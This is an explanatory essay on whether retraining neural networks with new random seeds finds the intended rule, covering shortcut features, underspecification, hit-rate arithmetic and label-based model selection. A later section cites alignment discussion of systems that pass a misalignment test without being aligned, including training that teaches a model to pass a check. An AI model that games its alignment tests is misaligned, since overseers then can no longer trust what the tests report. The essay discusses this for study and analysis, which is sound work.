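# Do repeated training runs from random initialisations find the intended generalisation?

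## Training data that several rules fit

In supervised learning, a common form of machine learning, a program learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs. Usually, several rules fit all of the examples but label some new inputs differently. Neural networks, the programs behind most AI today, start training from random numbers, so two training runs on the same examples can produce different rules. One might therefore expect at least one of many runs to produce the rule the designer intended.

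Suppose a designer wants a network to sort pictures of simple objects into three classes. Every training picture in class 1 shows a red circle, every picture in class 2 a green triangle, and every picture in class 3 a blue square. Colour and shape are both features, meaning properties of the input that predict the label, and either is enough for a perfect score on these pictures. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets of this kind in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, where properties such as colour, shape and size always vary together.

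The table gives the class of each possible object, first under a rule based only on colour and then under one based only on shape.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Triangle | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Square | 1 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

All the training pictures lie on the diagonal, where the rules agree. The rules disagree in the other six cells. For example, a blue triangle belongs to class 3 by colour and class 2 by shape. A disambiguating example is an input on which the candidate rules give different answers, and this training set contains none.

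Accuracy on held-out data, the usual check on a trained model, cannot show which rule the network learned. Developers set these pictures aside at random before training, so they are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training data. They too are red circles, green triangles and blue squares, and both rules score 100%. Separating the rules requires out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source. On an even mixture of all nine combinations, a network that follows colour perfectly scores one third when marked by shape, because one shape in three happens to match each colour. Scimeca and colleagues proved more generally that, with L classes, a model that follows one feature perfectly scores 1/L when marked by any other, so no model can follow both rules perfectly.

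More rules than "colour" and "shape" fit the training data. The data fix the labels of three of the nine colour-shape combinations, and each of the other six could receive any of three labels, so 3⁶ = 729 labellings fit. Most of them follow no simple rule. Trained networks do not learn all 729 equally often, even though the training labels rule none of them out. In the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, colour came out far ahead across ten random starts.

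### What happens in a run, and what a seed changes

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a picture, into a score for each class. The weights are the adjustable numbers in it. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels. A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, which is −log q for an example where the network gave the correct label probability q. It is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero.

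*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes a landscape in which each point is a choice of weights and the height is the loss. Gradient descent measures the slope at the current point, steps downhill by an amount proportional to the steepness, and repeats. Random initialisation sets the starting point by giving the weights small random values.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a single artificial neuron with two weights and an offset. After 500 passes over its data, the neuron classified every training example correctly, and its weights pointed within 2.2 degrees of a direction that a person had worked out by hand. The random start hardly matters for a single neuron of this kind because its loss landscape has one valley. Larger networks have loss landscapes with many valleys, and different starts can lead to different ones.

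If a network that follows the colour rule and one that follows the shape rule are equally confident in their answers, they give identical probabilities on every training picture, so their losses are equal. Further training also does little to convert one into the other. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* works through a simple classifier in which each example's contribution to the gradient is its prediction error multiplied by its feature values. Once the errors are close to zero, so are the contributions, whichever feature produced the correct answers. The choice between colour and shape is therefore mostly settled by the time the network fits its data.

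A run is one training of a model, from its starting weights to its final weights. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. A new seed usually changes more than the starting weights. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained image generators several hundred times. The seed set the starting weights, the order of the examples and the noise that the training method adds at every step. They varied one source at a time and measured how much a standard score of image quality differed between runs. Varying only the noise reproduced 77% of the full spread, compared with 67% for starting weights and 51% for example order.

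They also retrained one model 24 times with every seed held fixed. Tiny arithmetic differences between parallel processors still made the final weights differ, typically by 5 to 6% of their overall size, so fixing the seeds on large hardware does not exactly reproduce a run. The quality score barely changed.

In language models too, starting weights and data order contribute about equally to the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs per condition for a model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Final loss doesn't determine which rule a run learned, because two runs with the same loss can follow different rules, as the coloured shapes show.

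Changing the seed can leave much of a training run unchanged. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, the seed set the starting weights but did not affect the shuffling of the data, so all three runs in each group saw the examples in the same order. Fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an already trained model to a new task, narrows the variation further. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes runs of BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, in which only the 2,048 weights in the final layer started at random. Nearly all the others started at the values from earlier training. If that training has already made colour easier to read off than shape, a new random final layer probably won't change much. Readers therefore need to know what the seeds changed before they can conclude much from a report that fifty seeds all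 gave the same rule.

### Shortcuts, intended rules and underspecified training

The intended rule is the way the designer wanted the model to label new inputs. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but not where the model will be used. In the coloured shapes example, if the designer wanted the model to sort by shape, and it will later be given blue triangles, colour is the shortcut. If the designer had wanted it to sort by colour, shape would be the shortcut, even with the same pictures.

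*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced much of this vocabulary. It groups decision rules into nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also succeed on new in-distribution data, and only some of those still work as intended when conditions change. Shortcut rules pass the first two tests and fail the third. In one small example from the paper, a network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels to tell them apart. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved.

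This also happens outside toy data. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

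*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Some define it by its failure on new data, others by the absence of a causal link between feature and label. The paper itself calls a feature a shortcut only relative to another feature, based on inputs where the two conflict. For the coloured shapes, these definitions pick out the same feature once someone has named the intended rule. On natural data they can pick out different features, because a non-causal feature may keep predicting the label for years.

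A training setup is underspecified if several rules score equally well under it but differ on new inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define underspecification using the set of models that a setup could return with nearly the same expected loss. Even if one of these models behaves as intended, the setup may return another, because nothing in the setup distinguishes them. The researchers found that changing only the random seed could change how a model behaved on specially designed tests, in applications from medical imaging to language.

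D'Amour and colleagues distinguish training data that several rules fit equally well from data that a shortcut fits better than the intended rule. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous. The marks convey some of the doctor's judgement, including information that may not be visible in the image, so the most accurate model on such data has to use the ink. A run that learns the intended rule then has a higher loss than one that learns the shortcut. Repeated runs therefore look promising only where the intended rule fits the training data at least as well as any other rule.

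The data can instead give shape a slight advantage. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of telling white swans from bears, where shape almost always works but colour fails on polar bears. The coloured shapes fall exactly between these two situations, because colour and shape fit the labels equally well.

### Finding out which feature a model uses

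One method is to test the network on recombined features, for example by showing it a blue triangle and noting whether it answers 3 or 2. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) applied this to pictures with four shapes and four textures, where the correct label was the shape and the texture usually matched it in training. A small network scored 89.4% on matching pictures and 5.6% on conflicting ones, where it chose the class of the texture 87.9% of the time. The same kind of network could learn the shape rule, since it scored 81.2% on conflicting pictures when it was first trained on pictures with random textures.

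The other method, used by Shah and colleagues, is to replace one feature's value in each test input with one drawn at random from the data, leaving the rest of the input unchanged. The feature then carries no information about the label. With two equally common classes, accuracy falls to 50% if the model relies on that feature alone and doesn't change if the model ignores it. For the coloured shapes, randomising colour would reduce a colour-following network's accuracy from 100% to one third, and randomising shape would have no effect.

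The methods can give different results for a network that uses both features. Suppose a network gives colour twice as much weight as shape. It puts every blue triangle in class 3, just as a pure colour network would, and randomising shape leaves its accuracy at 100%. Randomising shape changes only its scores, so it is useful to compare those as well, as Shah and colleagues did. If all the pictures are grey and the contributions from colour cancel out, shape alone still gives the right answer every time. The conflict test therefore correctly classes this as a colour network, and the grey pictures correctly show that it can classify the pictures accurately without colour.

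This difference is central to a current dispute about how networks classify photographs. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, often follow texture when it conflicts with shape, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objected to inferring reliance from such forced choices. It measured how much accuracy networks lost when one kind of information was removed, and concluded that they depend mainly on local shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) replied that an operation that removes shape may do more damage to an image than one that removes texture. They estimated how much each operation reduced the differences between categories, and compared operations that reduced them by similar amounts.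 Under this comparison, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from distortion, which breaks up shape.

That result depends on the two operations and on how damage is measured. Artificial pictures largely avoid this difficulty, because the experimenter can generate every combination of features. Claims about which rule a run has learned are therefore better supported for coloured shapes than for photographs.

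### Every run, some run, or a run that someone can identify

The claim that repeated runs find the intended rule can mean that every run finds it, that at least one does, or that someone can pick out a run that did. Let the hit rate p be the probability that one run of a given training setup learns the intended rule. The first meaning requires p to be 1 or close to it. The second requires only that p is above zero and that the designer can do enough runs. The third also requires a way to tell the models apart other than in-distribution accuracy. With p = 0.01, a thousand runs would yield about ten models with the intended rule and about 990 others with the same in-distribution accuracy.

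Path dependence, the degree to which small changes in training alter how the final model generalises, partly determines how far p is from zero or one. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, thought that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others are not.

An experiment on strings of brackets supports that view. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network used in language models, to accept or reject such strings. Two rules fitted every training string: accept if the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, or accept if the brackets nest properly. The researchers used 18 settings of network size and training, and ran each with every combination of five seeds for the starting weights and three for the data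 order. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. The two rules disagree on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, and there most models clearly followed one rule or the other. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. None of the 90 single-layer networks learned nesting, so training more of them with new seeds would probably not have produced one that did.

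Li and colleagues also tried to identify the rule without using disambiguating examples. They looked at attention, the part of a Transformer that determines how much each position in the input contributes, while the models processed ordinary strings. Models whose attention tracked the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones usually followed the nesting rule. Some of these attention components worked against the rule that their presence predicted, so the pattern is better read as a sign of the rule than as the mechanism behind it. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew both candidate rules and could check their predictions against strings on which the two rules gave different answers. A designer who has not thought of the alternative rule would have little idea which pattern to look for.

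Disambiguating examples are the more direct way to identify a network that has learned the intended rule. A designer who has pictures of blue triangles, and knows which class they belong in, can use them to select among a thousand trained networks. This is awkward for the strategy of repeated training runs, because the designer could also add those pictures to the training set, and the colour rule would then no longer fit.

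## Why restarting training should eventually succeed, and what that assumes

A designer who keeps disambiguating examples out of the training set can still retrain with new seeds until some network learns the intended rule. The argument that this must eventually work has three premises:

- Each run has a hit rate p above zero.
- The runs are independent, so the outcome of one does not alter the chances of another.
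- Someone can recognise a run that learned the intended rule.

If each run finds the intended generalisation with probability p, then n independent runs all fail to find it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, even if p is tiny.

To find out how many runs are enough, the designer picks a tolerable risk α that every run misses and solves (1 − p)ⁿ = α for n, which gives n = ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (de Amorim, 2026), a paper on sorting data into groups, gives the same formula in its survey of existing rules for choosing the number of restarts.

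| Hit rate p | Runs for a 95% chance of a hit | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p runs. With only 1/p runs, such as 100 runs at a hit rate of 1%, the chance is about 63%.

Misses also limit how large p is likely to be. If n runs produce no hits, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that a higher p would have had less than a 5% chance of producing n misses in a row. After 300 misses, the limit is 1%. The approximation is slightly too high for small n. After ten misses it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. So even if ten random starts all gave colour networks, one run in four could still give a shape network.

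In Li and colleagues' experiment on strings of brackets, none of the 90 single-layer networks learned the nesting rule. Estimates of their chance of learning it depend heavily on what counts as a separate run. If all 90 had the same chance, it is probably below about 3%. But they came from six settings with fifteen runs each, and fifteen failures only put the upper limit for one setting at 18%. Those fifteen runs also reused five sets of starting weights. If the starting weights alone determine which rule a network learns, the fifteen runs count as only five independent ones, and the limit rises to 45%.

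### A hit rate above zero can still be useless

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that restarts will succeed. *BLOC* (2026), a paper on estimating how variables vary together, proves this for a search over a bounded region. Each run starts at a random point on a grid, independently of the earlier runs, and the chance of starting near the best solution does not shrink to zero as the grid becomes finer. With probability one, the search therefore comes within any chosen distance of the best solution after finitely many runs.

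A similar argument suggests that p is above zero for many neural networks. Suppose a network with certain weights follows the shape rule and labels every training picture correctly and confidently. A network with very similar weights behaves almost the same way, and training barely changes it because its errors are already near zero. If the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve, which gives every region some probability, a run will occasionally start that close.

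This guarantees success only because some random start will eventually land on the answer, which is hopeless to wait for with many weights. Suppose a start is good enough if each weight falls within the right tenth of its range. With two weights, one start in a hundred qualifies. With a thousand weights, which is still a very small network, one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does.

Training can move the weights a long way, so the true hit rate may be far higher than this. It depends on the intended rule's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends at that rule. If the seed changes only the starting weights, p is the probability that a random start falls in this basin. We can't tell from the restart argument how large the basin is. For a designer who can do a thousand runs, a hit rate of one in a million is not much different from zero, since a 95% chance of at least one success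 would take about three million runs.

Small experiments show why this is a concern. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), each input combined four small pictures, such as a handwritten digit and a vehicle, and any one of the four was enough to predict the label. The researchers trained eight networks in the ordinary way and picked the best one for each picture type. When only the digit predicted the label, the best network scored 99.8%. When only one of the other three types did, even the best network scored at about chance. Eight failures in eight runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so this doesn't show that p was negligible, but the result is not encouraging.

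Runs can also all learn the same compromise. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, made a toy problem with three input features and independently trained several models with different seeds. Each model used a roughly equal mix of the three features. A designer who wanted a model that used only one of them would not have found it among these runs.

### Runs share a hit rate that nobody knows

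Independence between runs seems the easiest assumption to satisfy. De Amorim proves it for k-means++, the grouping method in that paper. With the data fixed, each run draws its starting point from the same distribution, separately from the other runs, and that starting point determines the rest of the run. The same reasoning applies to neural networks if each new seed redraws all the random choices.

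However, this proof is about runs of one fixed setup, which all share the same value of p, and the designer doesn't know that value. Suppose the designer thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 10%. If it is 0, no number of runs will produce a hit. The chance of at least one hit in n runs is therefore ½ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which never rises above 50%.

The chance of a hit in a hundred runs is just under 50%. Averaging the two possibilities first gives a hit rate of 5%, and putting that into the original formula gives 99.4%. This is too high because every run shares the same p, so uncertainty about p does not average out over more runs.

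Misses should also lower the designer's estimate of p. If p is 10%, thirty runs all miss with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2%. If p is 0, they are certain to miss. If the designer initially considers these two values equally likely, then by Bayes' rule thirty misses reduce the probability that p is 10% from 50% to 0.042/1.042, or about 4%. The next run then has about a 0.4% chance of a hit, compared with 5% for the first run. A single hit would rule out zero, and every later run would have a 10% chance.

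A more realistic spread of beliefs than the two-value example leads to the same difficulty. Suppose a designer doesn't know the order of magnitude of p and spreads belief evenly over the six powers of ten between one in a million and one. Then 300 runs give about a 45% chance of at least one hit, and 3,000 runs give about 62%. Each tenfold increase in the number of runs adds roughly 17 percentage points, at least until the runs number in the hundreds of thousands. If the designer instead considered every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, 299 runs would give a 99.7% chance. I think that starting point is too generous for this problem, because it gives only a 1% chance to all hit rates below 1%.

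The results of earlier runs can help a designer decide when to stop. De Amorim's criterion draws on Good and Turing's estimate of the chance that the next run will produce a new outcome, which is the number of outcomes seen exactly once divided by the number of runs so far. A designer could apply this to trained networks by grouping them according to their answers on unlabelled blue triangles and similar pictures. If 298 of 300 networks gave the same pattern of answers and the other two each gave a different one, the chance of another new pattern would be about 2 in 300. The estimate is unreliable after only a few runs, and a new pattern might not be the intended one.

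Changing the setup can help more than adding runs. Suppose the designer tries ten setups with 30 runs each, and each setup independently has a 50% chance of a 10% hit rate and a 50% chance of a zero hit rate. The chance of at least one hit is then above 99%, compared with about 50% for 300 runs of a single setup. This advantage depends on the setups failing for different reasons, which is doubtful. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, warn that different network designs do not necessarily behave very differently, and that even convolutional networks and Transformers for images fail in similar ways.

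The same issue came up in a discussion of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical developer with a list of training ideas, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned system. The developer tries them in random order until a system passes a test. A commenter objected that the successes would be correlated, because many of the ideas would work if alignment is easy and almost none would if it is hard. Someone agreed in reply but argued that testing would still help if some ideas worked and others failed.

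### Recognising a hit when every loss is equal

Restarting is routine in optimisation, where it works well partly because a good result is easy to recognise. For example, k-means++ sorts data points into k groups. It picks k starting centres at random, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points, until nothing changes. Different starts can produce different groupings, so users run it many times and keep the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between points and their centres. De Amorim cites a study in which 100 repetitions of the older k-means method cut the share of wrong clusters from about 15% to 6%.

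Users of k-means++ don't know p either, but they have a score that ranks the runs. De Amorim proved that the nth run has at most a 1/n chance of scoring better than all earlier runs, whatever the data. Because users can keep the best-scoring run, more runs never worsen the score of the chosen result.

Colour and shape networks can have equal losses, so the designer can't use loss to choose between them, and more data from the same source won't help. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, points out that an example on which all the candidates predict the same label cannot change their ranking by accuracy, since they are either all right or all wrong.

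Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad argue more generally that models only count as candidates if they have low in-distribution error, so low error cannot also identify the right one. They conclude that in-distribution accuracy is not a reliable way to choose a model for other conditions unless the designer makes further assumptions.

Several large comparisons found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. If this always held, a designer could keep the run with the highest in-distribution accuracy. But the pattern mostly comes from comparing models that differ in overall quality, under mild changes in the data, so it is little help in choosing between reruns that are equally accurate in distribution.

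The correlation can even be negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues studied tumour detection in tissue images from several hospitals. They took ten networks trained from different seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds, for between one and ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, the retrained versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did slightly worse on images from other hospitals. Most of this pattern came from the number of passes, not the retraining seed. Among models trained for ten passes, the negative correlation disappeared, and the models had nearly equal in-distribution accuracy but widely different accuracy elsewhere. Choosing by in-distribution accuracy would have been harmful in the first comparison and close to useless among the ten-pass models.

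### How many labels selection takes

To recognise a hit, the designer needs information that the training data lack. The simplest kind is a set of labelled target inputs, drawn from the conditions where the model will be used. Suppose a hit makes no errors on target inputs and each wrong run errs on at least a fraction r of them. The designer labels m randomly chosen target inputs and discards every run that gets any of them wrong.

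A wrong run gets one random target input right with probability at most 1 − r, and all m right with probability at most (1 − r)ᵐ. The chance that any of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. With N wrong runs, the chance that at least one survives is therefore at most N(1 − r)ᵐ. The wrong runs don't have to err independently for this to hold. To keep the risk below δ, the designer needs

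m ≥ ln(N/δ) / −ln(1 − r).

For 300 wrong runs, r = 0.1 and a 5% risk, this gives 83 labels. The number of labels grows only logarithmically with the number of wrong runs, so 3,000 wrong runs would need 105. The error fraction r matters much more. If the wrong runs err on only one target input in a thousand, the same guarantee for 300 runs takes about 8,700 labels.

For the coloured shapes, a network that uses only colour mislabels two thirds of an even mixture of all nine combinations, so eight labels are enough to eliminate 300 such networks with a 5% risk of missing any. But 729 ways of labelling the nine combinations fit the training pictures, and some differ from the shape rule on only one combination. Eliminating 300 networks that differ this little would take 74 labels.

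Real hits make some errors too, so the designer usually has to compare accuracies instead of requiring a perfect score. Lee and colleagues showed that if the best candidate's error rate is lower than the next best's by Δ, then 2 ln(2N/δ)/Δ² random labels are enough to select it from N candidates with a risk of error of at most δ. With 300 candidates, a gap of 10 percentage points and a 5% risk, that is 1,879 labels, more than twenty times as many as before. With a gap of 50 points, it is only 76. These are worst-case guarantees, and fewer labels will often be enough.

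The designer can also save labels by choosing which inputs to label. When candidates are compared by accuracy, only inputs on which they disagree can affect the choice, as Kuboyama notes. One labelled blue triangle separates a pure colour network from a pure shape network, whereas random target inputs may include many red circles. But if all 300 runs learned colour, they agree on every picture, so the designer can't use disagreement to choose inputs. Labelling random inputs would at least show that all the candidates are wrong.

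Models that make the same predictions can still differ in which errors they make confidently. This matters when a system acts only on its most confident answers and passes the rest to a person. Kuboyama compared models on a measure that takes this into account in 108 conditions. In every condition, labelling the examples on which the models disagreed was enough to choose between them by accuracy, but not by this measure. Choosing by this measure required labels for more than half of the examples on average.

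Practical methods can work with few labels. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that repeatedly picks the example whose label is expected to reveal most about which model is best. Across 26 selection tasks, it found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. The method starts by using the combined prediction of all the candidates as a rough guide to the correct answers. That is sensible for a varied collection of good models, but it could be a poor start for repeated runs. If 297 networks follow colour and three follow shape, the combined prediction follows colour, so the method would initially favour the wrong networks. New labels could correct this, but the published label counts may not apply to repeated runs.

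The missing information can come from heat maps as well as labels. Lee and colleagues also used heat maps to show which parts of an image affected a model's answer. In a task with a digit beside a photograph of a vehicle, one model used the digit and the other used the vehicle, and heat maps for a single training image were enough to tell them apart. The person looking at the heat maps still had to know that the vehicle was the intended feature.

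### When false passes outnumber hits

A test that occasionally passes a wrong run can be good enough for checking one model but work badly for finding a rare correct one. Suppose p is 0.5%, every hit passes the test, and 1% of wrong runs also pass. A thousand runs yield about five hits and 995 wrong runs, of which about ten pass, so about two-thirds of the passes are wrong runs. More runs would produce more passes, but the proportion would stay the same.

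If p is the hit rate, f is the false-pass rate and every hit passes, the chance that a passing run is a hit is p / (p + (1 − p)f). At a hit rate of 0.5%, f must be about one in 3,800 for 95% of passing runs to be hits. If wrong runs err on a tenth of target inputs, a test of 79 random labels achieves this on average, while 44 labels are enough for a false-pass rate of 1%. A test that sometimes rejects hits is less of a problem, because the designer can make up for the lower effective hit rate with more runs.

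*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* works through the same arithmetic for its imagined developer. If 10% of systems are aligned, and the test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If only 1% are aligned, and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the chance is 2%.

Experimental evidence of this limit comes from a related practice, in which a language model writes programs until one passes a set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, generated at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark and checked those that passed the standard tests against a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some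 weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by a stronger model. When the researchers penalised false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

Their explanation is that tasks needing many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. Similarly, when p is uncertain, the more training runs fail before one passes, the less likely that pass is to be a hit. For the designer who thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 10%, with a 1% false-pass rate, a pass on the first run has an 84% chance of being a hit. If thirty runs fail and the next one passes, the chance is only 29%, because the failures suggest that p is zero.

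### Training on the labels instead

All of this requires labelled target inputs, and training on those inputs instead might make hundreds of runs unnecessary. This is a serious objection to repeated runs, because anyone who can recognise the intended rule can usually also teach some of it to a model.

The main reply is that choosing among finished candidates takes fewer labels than training. In the simplified nine-cell picture, adding a blue triangle, labelled by shape, to the training data excludes the colour rule but leaves 243 of the 729 labellings, so training could still end at a rule that treats blue triangles as an exception. If the designer already has one colour network and one shape network, the same label is enough to choose between them.

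Lee and colleagues compared the two uses on pictures of birds. In the training set, every waterbird appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They trained two classifiers to disagree on unlabelled pictures and used a few labels to choose between them. With four labels, this did better than two other methods with 128. One of those methods added the labelled pictures to the training set, and the other retrained the final layer on them. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the disagreeing classifiers also learned from unlabelled pictures that included the combinations missing from the training set.

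It also doesn't show that selection would make ordinary repeated runs succeed. When Lee and colleagues applied their selection step to two independently trained networks, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 36.0%, compared with 34.8% when the two networks' predictions were combined without selection. The disagreeing classifiers reached 82.4%. Two runs are too few to show what 300 would have produced, but selection can only find the intended rule if at least one run has learned it.

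Another reason to hold labels back is that training on a test can spoil it. A network trained on a few blue triangles may get those right without learning the shape rule, so its success on them tells us nothing about its other answers. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that the same applies to alignment tests. Training against a test may teach a system to pass without making it aligned, whereas discarding failures and starting again leaves the test's error rates unchanged. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, argues that no general rule follows, because some signals are more useful in training and others are better kept for testing.

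The designer can divide disambiguating examples between training and selection. Suppose there are 100 labelled target inputs, and training on 56 of them raises the hit rate from 1% to 50%. Five runs then give a better than 95% chance of a hit, instead of 299. With at most five wrong runs to eliminate, the 44 remaining labels are enough for selection at r = 0.1 and a 5% risk. Whether 56 labels would raise the hit rate that far depends on the task, but even a much smaller improvement could save more computing than using those labels for selection would.

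## What theory says about which rule training reaches

The number of runs a designer needs depends mainly on the hit rate, the share of runs that learn the intended rule. Repeated misses can put an upper limit on this rate but can't explain it, so theorists have tried to derive it from the mathematics of networks. Some count how many choices of weights produce each rule, and others follow the weights through training. They largely agree that some rules are far more likely than others, but their models differ on whether the random seed decides the outcome or makes no difference.

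### Counting the weights behind each rule

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports which rules networks follow when their weights are drawn at random, without any training. The main example is a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and each can receive either answer, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all these rules were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly all follow different ones.

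Some rules came up repeatedly. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the most common rule has a probability of about 1%, and the r-th most common has 1/r of that probability. If the curve holds for all the rules, the probabilities of the most and least likely rules differ by about 39 orders of magnitude.

The common rules were simple ones, as the researchers expected from a general result about random inputs to a fixed calculation:

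P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the rule f. K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that generates f's complete list of answers. No program can calculate that length exactly for every rule, so the researchers used a substitute based on how far a compression method can shorten the list. The constants a and b depend on the network design but not on the rule. If a were 1, each extra bit of complexity would halve the upper limit on P(f), and ten extra bits would lower it about a thousandfold.

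The formula gives only an upper limit on a rule's probability, so a simple rule can still be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues add that rules drawn at random usually have probabilities close to the limit, but this doesn't determine the probability of any particular rule. The mathematical argument also doesn't prove that networks favour some rules over others. It only gives the form that such a preference would take. The evidence that networks have one comes from the counts.

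The formula describes randomly drawn weights, not trained ones. One way to connect the two is to discard every random network that gets a training example wrong. The share of the remaining networks that follow rule f is P(f)/P(U), where P(U) is the combined probability of all the rules that fit the training data. This would also be the share of training runs that reach f if training were equally likely to end at any weights that fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that training comes close to this, and called the assumption informal.

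For the coloured shapes, the formula helps explain why a network rarely learns one of the hundreds of irregular labellings that also fit the training pictures. It is less useful for comparing colour with shape. In the table of nine combinations, the two rules are equally simple, since swapping rows and columns turns one into the other. They differ in simplicity only when the input consists of pixels, because a program can read an object's colour from a single pixel inside it but has to compare many pixels to find its shape. That suggests a higher limit for colour, but we can't calculate a hit rate without values for a, b and K.

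### Does gradient descent matter?

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise well because most settings of their weights that fit the training data also generalise well. Gradient descent then matters only as a practical way to find weights that fit. Other researchers think gradient descent itself steers towards particular solutions. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of examples at each step. In papers from 2021 and 2025, Mingard and colleagues analysed it as a form of Bayesian sampling. On that view, the probability that training reaches a rule is roughly proportional to the rule's share of the weights that fit.

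Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested the idea by training networks without gradients. One of their methods, guess-and-check, draws uniformly random weights until a set of them classifies every training example correctly. With small training sets, methods of this kind reached about the same test accuracy as stochastic gradient descent. This is good evidence that gradient descent isn't always necessary for generalisation, but guessing is practical only on small training sets. If random networks assigned each example to one of two classes by coin toss, fitting ten examples would take about a thousand guesses and fitting fifty would take about 10¹⁵.

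*Neural Redshift* (2024) interprets these results differently. It reproduced them with another loss function, but not with a network design built to have no preference for simple functions. It concludes that the preference for simplicity comes from how a network's design turns weights into functions. Bad solutions with low loss exist, but random sampling seldom finds them.

Two newer results make the dispute harder to settle in general, because even in a simplified model the answer depends on the model's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studied matrix factorisation, where the model multiplies several tables of weights together. The paper proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as this model gets wider, and that gradient descent can do better. It also proves that guess-and-check improves as the model gets deeper.

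Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for standard networks with continuous weights. The result applies when the weights are drawn uniformly from all settings within a fixed range that fit n training examples. If a much smaller network of width w and depth d could also explain the data, then with high probability a large network of width W and depth D has an error rate on new inputs of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

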